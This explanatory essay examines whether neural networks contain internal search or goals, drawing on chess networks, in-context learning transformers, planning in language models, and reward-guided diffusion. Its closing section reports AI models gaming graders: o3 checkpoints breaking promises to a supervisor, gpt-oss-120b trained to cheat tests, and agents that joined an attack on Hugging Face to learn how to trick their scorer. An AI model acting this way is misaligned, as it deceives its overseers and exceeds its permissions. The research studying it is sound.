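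The network could produce this result by comparing the lines or, more simply, by working out each one separately. The probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to one, so anything that makes line B less attractive makes line A more probable. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 does seem to carry information for each line independently. In that case, the network would score first moves partly by what follows them and compare the scores only at the output. Scoring moves this way is closer to search than what an ordinary image classifier does, although a classifier's probabilities also have to add up to one. Cruz could still detect the player's fourth move in the network's activations, though only weakly, and says the results cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

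Besides the part that chooses moves, the network has a *value head*, which explicitly estimates the chance of winning from a given board. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the move the network chooses can conflict with this estimate. They applied the network's final move-choosing stage to the activations of earlier layers to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The same filters produced 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

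Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching had the same pattern of effects as before, and a probe could read the player's second move in up to 79 per cent of these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the boards after the correct move and after its chosen move, the value head rated the correct one higher in 97.0 per cent of cases. This comparison favours the network a little, since judging a board after a move is easier than finding the move, but it shows that the network's own estimate of winning does not determine its choice.

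The last layers seem to favour safe play. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a mixed set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved. The original mistakes did not come from the training objective. When the researchers ran the search that had supplied the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. A network with winning as its stable goal would play these sacrifices, but this one combines look-ahead with habits that usually help it win and sometimes override the look-ahead.

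Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a search, so it had a search to compress, unlike an image denoiser. Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, may have learned to plan without a search to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies, by Bush and co-authors (2025) and Taufeeque and co-authors (2026), that found planning circuits in these networks and showed that the circuits affect the output. Bush and co-authors describe their network's training as model-free reinforcement learning, which means the network learned from rewards without being given a model of the game to search.

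### Fitting a model within a single pass

The clearest candidate for an internal objective comes from much smaller networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item is a list of numbers, and a matrix Φ turns each item into the next. Φ is fixed within each sequence but changes from one sequence to another, so to predict well, the network has to estimate it from the earlier items.

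One way to do this is to choose the Φ that minimizes the squared error on those items:

L(Φ) = ½‖s_2 − Φ·s_1‖² + … + ½‖s_t − Φ·s_{t−1}‖²

Gradient descent can approach this Φ step by step. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, so that Φ is a single number, and the starting guess is 0. The slope at 0 is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the guess rises to 1, and the prediction for the next item is 1 × 4 = 4. The next two steps raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction to 6 and then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8.

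Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one simplified attention layer can carry out such a step. The layer compares the current item with each earlier one by multiplying them, uses the results to weight the items that came next, and adds everything up. In the example, it computes

0.1 × [2·(1·4) + 4·(2·4)] = 4

which is the same prediction as before. The weights of the network do not change. Only its activations do, and Φ never appears in them as a separate number.

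Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single-layer networks and found that they matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly, both in their predictions and in the pattern of their weights. In the one-dimensional example, a step size of 0.2 would have taken Φ from 0 straight to 2, because 0.2 is one divided by the sum of squares 1² + 2². With several dimensions, no single step size suits every direction, so they propose that the layers of deeper networks first rescale the current item by a suitable amount in each direction. After enough rescaling, one step reaches the best fit.

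In a network with six simplified layers, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. In ordinary transformers, probes read both the rescaled item and the next item more accurately from later layers. Transformers with three and seven layers made about the same errors as three and seven steps of the proposed method, respectively. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, because two methods can make similar errors for different reasons. The experiments did not alter a network's current estimate of Φ to test whether later layers would correct it.

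The networks meet an unusual part of the definition. They have a fairly stable goal but no plan, and they improve one estimate without comparing several. The attention layer computes the slope of L but not its value, so it has a direction without an explicit evaluation, a distinction the last section drew for denoisers. The goal persists even where it does harm. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks alternating questions and answers, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, where each answer depended only on its own question. The networks learned from these examples, but not as well as they could have, because they were also fitting the step from each answer to the next question, as if the whole list were one sequence. With n examples, this adds n − 1 meaningless pairs to the n − 1 or so useful ones.

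Still, this goal is only to predict the next item, which is what training rewarded, and it concerns nothing outside the sequence. The task was also ideal for finding a clean algorithm because the simplest sequences all required the same kind of calculation, whereas natural text requires different kinds.

### Planned words in language models

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to break the activations down into features, ideally one for each concept. Transcoders work like the sparse autoencoders of the last section, but learn to predict a layer's output from its input.

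The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and it had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these features by five made it much more likely to do so, while strengthening random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor strengthening the features had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and apparently needs no plan.

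The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features that promote the right article, as it would if the model reasoned back from the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much weaker effects. The model also represented the number before choosing the verb in sentences where it had to write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 2 dogs". This result is harder to explain by the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Similar tests in Spanish, with "el" and "la", were less successful.

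This is planning one word ahead, but poetry can require more. Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit" and had a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. Changing this feature changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, so the plan met both the forward and backward requirements.

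Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 models, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, or up to 60 per cent if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. So the features influence the word that ends the couplet.

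But the model did not write the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, and had the model finish them while pushing it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded equally often with both. Tracing the features suggests that the rhyme has little influence on most of the line, and that features marking the approaching end of the line then make the model attend to the end of the first line for the sound to rhyme with.

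They did find a few features for particular words that seemed to shape short phrases, such as "in the night". When they added such features to passages from children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But few outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it properly.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in these models is piecemeal. The circuit for "an" is different from the one for couplets, and a model can have one without the other, depending on its size and on how much each helps reduce the training loss. They also point out that training may reward planning only weakly, because if the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". These models are small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so their failures are weak evidence about the largest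 models of 2026.

The plans in Qwen-3 and Claude are real in the sense that changing them changes the text. As Hanna and Ameisen describe the two studies, neither shows the model scoring "rabbit" against other rhymes, and "rabbit" is a target for only one line of verse. A stable goal would have to appear in the model's plans across many different texts.

### Imagined futures in a diffusion model

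Diffusion models can also produce explicit plans in their output. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess model that receives the current board and generates its next move along with the boards and moves that might follow, up to four moves in total. Since moves are symbols and not pixel values, noise is added by blanking out symbols instead of adding random numbers. The sampler starts with every symbol after the current board blank and fills them in over 20 steps. At each step, the model proposes all the missing symbols, and the sampler keeps those with the highest probability and blanks out the rest again. At the end, the program plays the first move and discards the rest of the sequence.

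Ye and colleagues labelled each training position with the best line of play for both sides, as calculated by Stockfish, a very strong conventional chess engine. After training on positions from 10,000 games, the diffusion model's move matched Stockfish's 41.3 per cent of the time. A similar network that predicted only the next move matched it 22.1 per cent of the time, or 27.3 per cent when combined with Monte Carlo tree search. The diffusion model's playing strength was 542 points above that of the version with tree search. The gain from learning about the future is large, although the version with tree search was a weak opponent because its value network was poor.

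The abstract calls this implicit search. The reason for doubt lies in another experiment, in which Ye and colleagues varied the futures used in training:

| Future shown in training | Agreement with Stockfish's next move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random boards and random moves | 22.7% |
| Random moves, with the boards they really lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves, with the boards they really lead to | 41.3% |

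Training the model on futures full of random moves gave almost the whole improvement, provided that the boards were correct. The first imagined board, however, was still the one that results from Stockfish's recommended move. If the model worked by searching for a strong continuation, this training should have ruined it. Futures that contained Stockfish's moves without the boards left the model at 15.1 per cent, worse than with no future at all. So most of the benefit seems to come from learning what a move does to the board.

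The model does not separately evaluate the lines it generates. Ye and colleagues tried adding Stockfish's estimates of who was winning, but this brought no improvement. The sampler keeps the symbols with the highest probability, but that probability measures confidence about what comes next in the data. It leads to good moves because all the lines in the data are good. The same program trained on beginners' games would assign high probability to beginners' moves. The sampler also doesn't compare complete lines of play, since it fills in only one.

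"Prediction" therefore describes the system better than "search" does, at least on the published results. Accuracy improves with more attention layers, which let the parts of the line affect one another, and slightly with more denoising steps. This is some evidence that the imagined future helps the model choose its move, but learning about the future might simply have given the network a better understanding of the current board. The main experiments don't test this by altering the imagined future and checking whether the first move changes. For example, if the model is about to take a pawn with its queen, one could add a reply that captures the queen to the imagined line, hold that reply fixed, and let the model fill in the rest. If the model then chose a different first move, and harmless replies had no such effect, it would be using the imagined future as a plan.

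### Whether search would be a separate part

None of these networks contains anything like a separate search program that could be inspected on its own. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, written in a training programme for alignment researchers in the winter of 2022, argues that we should not expect one. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search through possible moves, but chooses by intuition shaped by years of doing so. The essay therefore argues that researchers should look for "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities".

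The argument depends on how transformers compute. Each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and each layer has its own weights, so repeating a procedure ten times requires learning it in ten places. Ten steps of tree search would be a poor use of that space if rules of thumb could do better. On this view search develops by degrees, and there is no point at which a network suddenly becomes an optimizer. The cases above fit that description fairly well, since each has some parts of a search and lacks others:

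| Network | Plan | Evaluation | Comparison | Stable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network without tree search | Yes, in difficult puzzles | Yes, but it does not determine the move | Possible, perhaps only at the output | No, safe habits can override winning moves |
| Small transformers that continue sequences | No | Only the slope of an error | No | Yes, to predict the next item |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing couplets | Yes, the rhyming word | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
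| Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters | Yes, usually one word ahead | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Diffusion model for chess | It writes one, but its effect on the move is untested | No separate one | No | Not tested |

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems, such as packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity, will not rediscover the textbook algorithms, and neither will networks that play chess. It predicts that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both.

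The results so far are mixed. Qwen-3's planning is piecemeal, as the essay would lead us to expect. Leela's network also seems partly piecemeal. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture in the early layers to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning sacrifice, which looks like a stack of increasingly good heuristics. Cruz found that different heads matter depending on whether checkmate is near, but also that the same head carries information back from the player's second, third and fourth moves when the pattern of squares is similar, so the network does reuse a procedure. The small transformers studied by von Oswald and colleagues also learned something close to a textbook algorithm.

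Commenters on the essay raised that last possibility, citing earlier work on transformers that seem to learn by gradient descent. One argued that it can be worthwhile for a network to repeat a general procedure in every layer if this reduces the loss on many different tasks. Another expected a network to learn the exact algorithm for the packing problem if it had enough layers for the size of the bag. Someone replying for the essay said that the evidence for gradient descent was not yet conclusive, and that finding the exact packing algorithm would change their view "quite a bit".

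A more sceptical view is that search will hardly appear at all, because learned heuristics need less computation. Generating many options and discarding nearly all of them is wasteful, and training favours whatever gets the most accuracy from a network of a given size. This is a good argument against brute-force search inside a single pass. It is less persuasive against search that uses constraints to narrow the options early, as when a chess player considers only moves that stop a particular threat. Leela's network has also learned to look ahead despite the extra computation. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the network stores a goal separately from its heuristics, in a form that someone could replace with another goal for the same machinery to pursue. None of the experiments above has found such a goal.

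The argument about limited layers applies a little differently to image generators. A denoiser runs perhaps fifty times for each picture with the same weights, so it can repeat a computation in a way that a single pass can't. But in an ordinary sampler, only the noisy image passes from one run to the next. If the denoiser ranked several possible pictures at one step, it would have to store the ranking in the image or work it out again at the next step.

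## What changes when a reward or an outer search is added

The pictures people get from Stable Diffusion seldom come from the basic sampler alone. Users normally turn up the influence of the prompt, a service may make several pictures and deliver the best one, and developers often train the network further on ratings of its pictures. Each adds a criterion that the plain denoising loop lacks. One way to locate the criterion is to remove whatever does the scoring and see whether the effect remains.

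### Guidance

The usual way to strengthen a prompt is classifier-free guidance. At each step, the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the results. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) gives the formula as

guided score = w · (score with the prompt) + (1 − w) · (score without it)

If the score for a pixel is 2 with the prompt and 1 without it, w = 3 gives a guided score of 4. At w = 1 the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary sampler. An older method used a separate image classifier to provide the extra guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) showed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a diffusion model trained both with and without prompts can be guided without the classifier.

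Rearranging the formula shows what the push favours. The guided score is the score with the prompt plus w − 1 times the slope of

log [p(x | prompt) / p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(prompt | x), the probability that picture x has this prompt as its caption. Guidance therefore favours pictures that make their prompt easy to guess.

Suppose half the pictures captioned "a dog" are close-ups and half are park scenes with a small dog somewhere in them. A close-up has that caption with probability 0.6 and a park scene with probability 0.2, since people might caption the park scene in many other ways. If guidance multiplied each picture's probability by p(prompt | x)^(w − 1), close-ups would make up 75 per cent of the output at w = 2, 90 per cent at w = 3 and over 99 per cent at w = 5.5. The real effect doesn't match these figures exactly, because the sampler applies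 the formula separately at every noise level, but measurements show the same trend. In tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that two measures of variety fell as w rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing the starting noise more carefully restored some of the variety at every weight.

Guidance moves the sampler partway from sampling towards maximizing p(prompt | x), although the loop calculates only the slope of this quantity. The weight w is a number in the sampler's code, and setting it to 1 removes the effect without changing the denoiser.

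Diffusion planners apply guidance to actions. They are trained on recordings of, say, a robot's movements, so a sample is a sequence of future states and actions instead of a picture. Engineers train a second network to predict a plan's return, which is the total reward the robot would collect by following it. At each denoising step, the sampler adds the slope of this prediction to the ordinary correction. The robot carries out the beginning of the finished plan, then the program plans again from the robot's new state.

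If a robot arm in the recordings reaches a cup from the left and from the right equally often, a planner without the return network will choose each side about half the time. With a return network that favours short movements, it will mostly take the shorter route. With one that penalizes passing over a laptop on that route, the same denoiser will plan to go the other way. The whole system has an explicit objective and revises a plan to score better on it, so it comes much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than an image generator does. But engineers deliberately put the objective in a separate network that they can remove, and the chess model of Ye and colleagues had no such network.

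### Evolving the starting noise

Diffusion Evolution replaced the denoiser with an average over a population. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the denoiser and runs an evolutionary search around it. Its program, EvoSearch, draws a set of starting noises and runs the sampler on each to produce a picture. A separate network, called a reward model, then scores the pictures, for example by how well they fit the prompt.

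The program copies the noises behind the few best pictures into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other places, it holds tournaments, in which it picks several candidates at random and makes the one with the highest score a parent. In tournaments of four among 16 candidates, the best candidate takes part, and therefore wins, a quarter of the time, while the worst three can never win. Each parent then produces a child:

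child = √(1 − β²) · parent + β · z

where z is fresh noise and β sets the strength of the mutation. The square root keeps the variance at one, so the child is still a valid starting noise. With β = 0.5, the correlation between the parent's values and the child's is 0.87.

This inheritance is useful because similar noises tend to give pictures of similar quality, as He and colleagues found when they mapped noises by the scores of the resulting pictures. After evolving the starting noises, EvoSearch adds a little noise to the better half-denoised images, finishes denoising them and selects again. This avoids repeating the early denoising steps.

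This search has literal fitness, selection and inheritance, which the plain sampler lacked. Candidates compete for a limited number of places, and successful ones have offspring that resemble them. But all of this happens outside the denoiser, which receives no scores and processes an evolved noise like any other. If someone replaced the reward model with a random number generator, the first stage of the program would still select and mutate candidates, but the noises would keep their usual normal distribution and the pictures would be ordinary samples.

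He and colleagues describe their aim as drawing pictures from the distribution

p(x) · exp(r(x) / α) / Z

where p is the model's own distribution, r is the reward, and Z is the same kind of constant as in an energy-based model. The smaller α is, the more the reward counts. The simplified account of guidance above has the same form, with log p(prompt | x) as the reward and 1/(w − 1) as α. The selection and mutation steps do not contain α, though, so nothing guarantees that EvoSearch produces pictures in these proportions.

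In a test with ten pictures for each of ten prompts, EvoSearch had an average reward of 0.18 and a diversity score of 1.34, compared with 0.16 and 0.62 for best-of-N. The search also improved some qualities that its reward model did not measure, but worsened others. With the video generator Wan 1.3B, the average of six other ratings rose from 46.6 to 48.7, while the rating for obeying the laws of physics fell from 64.4 to 57.5.

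*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Jajal and colleagues, also evolves starting noises. It reports scores 3 to 35 per cent higher than those of its comparison methods on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. In a test with 50 rounds of search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its best algorithm scored 1.78, while the other methods scored between 1.15 and 1.72. The largest gap, 0.63, is 35 per cent of the higher score. Improvements are usually stated relative to the lower score, which would make it 55 per cent, but neither percentage means much because ImageReward has no natural zero. Best-of-N scored 1.37 with 2,500 pictures per prompt in this test but 1.49 with 240 in another, so the choice of prompts may matter as much as some of the differences between methods.

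The search can also raise a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which Jajal and colleagues call reward hacking. When the objective was a small JPEG file, one algorithm got the average down to 18 kilobytes, compared with 67 for best-of-N, by making nearly single-coloured pictures that left out what the prompt asked for. These resemble the blank images that Karczewski and colleagues found when they pushed a sampler towards high density. In both cases, the same weights make normal pictures without the push towards small files or high density.

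A search over starting noises can also reach noises that the denoiser handles badly. Like the pictures of static discussed earlier, nearly all starting noises lie at about the same distance from zero, and a search can move away from that distance. Jajal and colleagues therefore offer a version that only rotates the noise, which keeps its distance from zero the same.

### Training with a reward

Developers can instead use a reward to change the network's weights, after which the scorer is no longer needed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a series of decisions, following DDPO, a 2023 method by Black and co-authors. Each decision selects the next, slightly cleaner image based on the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The reward comes only when the image is finished.

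Reinforcement learning needs some variety to learn from, but flow-matching models normally add no randomness after the starting noise. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at each step and adjust the formula so that the distribution of images stays the same at every noise level. The training program then generates a group of pictures for one prompt, scores them and calculates for each

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

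For example, if four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, their advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The program changes the weights to make the steps leading to the fourth picture more probable and the steps leading to the others less probable.

At each step, the network's output sets the centre of a normal distribution, and fresh noise moves the image away from that centre in a random direction. The program makes a successful step more probable by shifting the centre towards where the noise moved the image. The noise does not depend on the reward, so the variation is undirected in the biologists' sense, and the program retains what worked. This is a better example of blind variation and selective retention than anything in the ordinary sampler, but it happens during training.

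*CANDOR* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses rewards only to compare samples from the same prompt. Adding 100 to all four scores in the example would leave the advantages unchanged. The network can therefore learn which pictures did better, but not how high any of them scored.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which a program checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. For counting, the reward falls in proportion to the error, so a picture of three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The model's overall accuracy rose from 63 to 95 per cent. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent.

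The same kind of checking program supplied the reward and graded the test, so the model may have learned partly to suit the checker. But its score for placing objects correctly also rose, from 0.29 to 0.54, on a different benchmark with other kinds of objects and relations. After reward training, the model keeps these gains without running the checker while it generates images, whereas guidance and evolving the noise have an effect only while the scoring continues.

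Successors have mostly made this training faster or changed the source of the reward. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TempFlow-GRPO reached 97 per cent on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, compared with 95 per cent in 5,600 for the original. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses preferences between pairs of pictures. *CANDOR* and *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) take the reward from the image model itself, and the second uses the model's confidence. If this works, the network must contain information that can be used to evaluate pictures. However, the training program extracts that information and compares the pictures, and the network need not do either while generating a picture.

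### What over-optimized pictures look like

Over-optimization means raising a score so far that the results get worse by other standards. To prevent it, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the outputs of the new network and the original one. They trained models with and without the penalty and rated the pictures by several measures that were not part of the reward:

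| Model | GenEval accuracy | Aesthetic score | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

*Liu and colleagues measured the last three columns on a separate set of prompts.*

Without the penalty, the model drew the right number of objects, but the pictures looked noticeably worse. The reward depended only on what the pictures contained, so it did not fall when their appearance got worse.

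A reward based on human preferences failed differently. The pictures remained attractive but converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. Ratings of individual pictures cannot detect this failure, because each picture is good by itself. Similarly, according to He and colleagues, reward training in general seeks out a few high-scoring kinds of output and neglects the rest. They are promoting search as the alternative, but Liu and colleagues' results support their criticism where training omits the penalty.

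With the penalty, most of the variety remained, although training took longer and some prompts still led to reward hacking. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) tries to reduce over-optimization further by regulating the limit on how much each update can change the probability of a step. These results support the critics in the dispute over the most face-like image, who expected that optimizing hard for a learned score would produce strange pictures. They also show that moderate optimization, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can improve pictures without much harm.

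### Why a shifted distribution does not show a goal

Since the reward-trained model draws four giraffes without supervision, one might conclude that it now has the goal of drawing four giraffes. The earlier example with two data points, −1 and +1, shows why this does not follow. Suppose we reward the output +1 until it is nine times as common as −1. The ideal denoiser for the new distribution is

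x̂_0 = tanh(√a · x / (1 − a) + 1.10)

This is the original formula plus a constant, half the logarithm of nine, which is the reward's entire effect. The formula does not predict which output will result, score it, or compare it with another.

A denoiser trained without any reward, on data in which +1 was nine times as common as −1, would have exactly the same formula as the rewarded one, so no test of the two finished denoisers could distinguish them. Someone could call the constant in the rewarded denoiser a very simple goal, but we would usually say that the unrewarded denoiser has learned how common +1 is, not that it wants to produce +1.

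The argument also applies to pictures. If training balances the average reward against a penalty for departing from the original distribution, the best result is the distribution p(x) · exp(r(x) / α) / Z from the discussion of EvoSearch. Liu and colleagues' penalty applies to every denoising step, so this describes their method only approximately. Ordinary training on a suitably weighted collection of pictures would lead to the same distribution. A tendency to produce four giraffes is therefore compatible with a stored goal and with many small changes to the direction of each denoising correction.

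A real network only approximates an ideal denoiser, so it might still store a goal if that were easier to learn than many separate changes. The improvement on five and six objects suggests that Liu and colleagues' model learned something general about number, but a better representation of number would explain this as well as a goal would. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one copy with the reward and another on a filtered set of pictures until both drew the right number equally often, then erase a giraffe from each copy's picture halfway through a run. If only the reward-trained copy regularly put one back, this would suggest that it does more than reproduce a distribution. Researchers would still have to look for an evaluation inside it, as in the experiment with the cat and the dog.

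### Language models that represent their grader

Reinforcement learning could have a deeper effect on language models that write code, use tools and act over many steps. Their training data includes a great deal about how developers train AI, so they can represent the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be the program that scores answers in training or one that checks them later.

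A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI change what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents indicating that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate behavior they have read about. The prompt also doesn't state the grader's preference, because a model might recognize such a statement as a test.

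They applied this to checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from a run that used reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model. These checkpoints had received no safety training. In one test, the model has promised something to a supervisor and must break the promise to finish a coding task. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
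|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues generally measure such gaps in log odds, using

gap = log[R_1 / (1 − R_1)] − log[R_2 / (1 − R_2)]

where R_1 and R_2 are the two rates. On this scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also increased during the run, on average. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, showed little change.

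The method needs two authorities whose preferences conflict. In early trials with only one, a model that learned of the grader's preference sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so following it could be a way of serving the user. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

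Demski suggested that an objective stored separately from knowledge of the world may matter most for misalignment. The late o3 checkpoint is some of the best evidence so far for such an objective in a trained model. Højmark and colleagues aimed to change only its beliefs, and its behaviour changed as we would expect if its objective had stayed fixed as "do what the grader rewards". By contrast, Liu and colleagues' experiments give no evidence that their image model represents its scorer at all.

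The experiment does not show how the checkpoint chooses. It might predict the grades of several actions and take the best, as an internal search would, or it might have learned a general habit of complying with whatever it associates with graders. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim. They also define reward-seeking relative to a particular setting, so a model that seeks reward when coding may not do so in ordinary conversation. The documents also changed more than one belief. Both sets made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

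There is a little evidence on this from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for training environments that are easier or harder to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This links the representation to the model's behaviour, but it does not establish whether the model uses it to compare possible actions.

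Some evidence comes from incidents rather than experiments. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. After that investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it. This fits reward-seeking well, but an agent that only wanted to pass the task in front of it might also study the scorer. The agents' written reasoning may also not reveal everything that determined their choice.

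Agents can also stop before a task is finished. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as collecting a set number of valid items. The agents could make many sensible moves yet stop before reaching that number. In some settings, ordinary control programs completed none of the tasks, while one that kept a list of the remaining work completed 25 to 50 per cent. When an agent of this kind persists, much of its persistence comes from the control program's code.

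An agent's instructions and notes can also preserve a goal, because the model rereads them at every step. Long pursuit of a goal is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain it, unless the pursuit continues after someone deletes the goal from the text. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the documents out of the prompt, so the beliefs about the grader and the tendency to act on them had to come from the weights.
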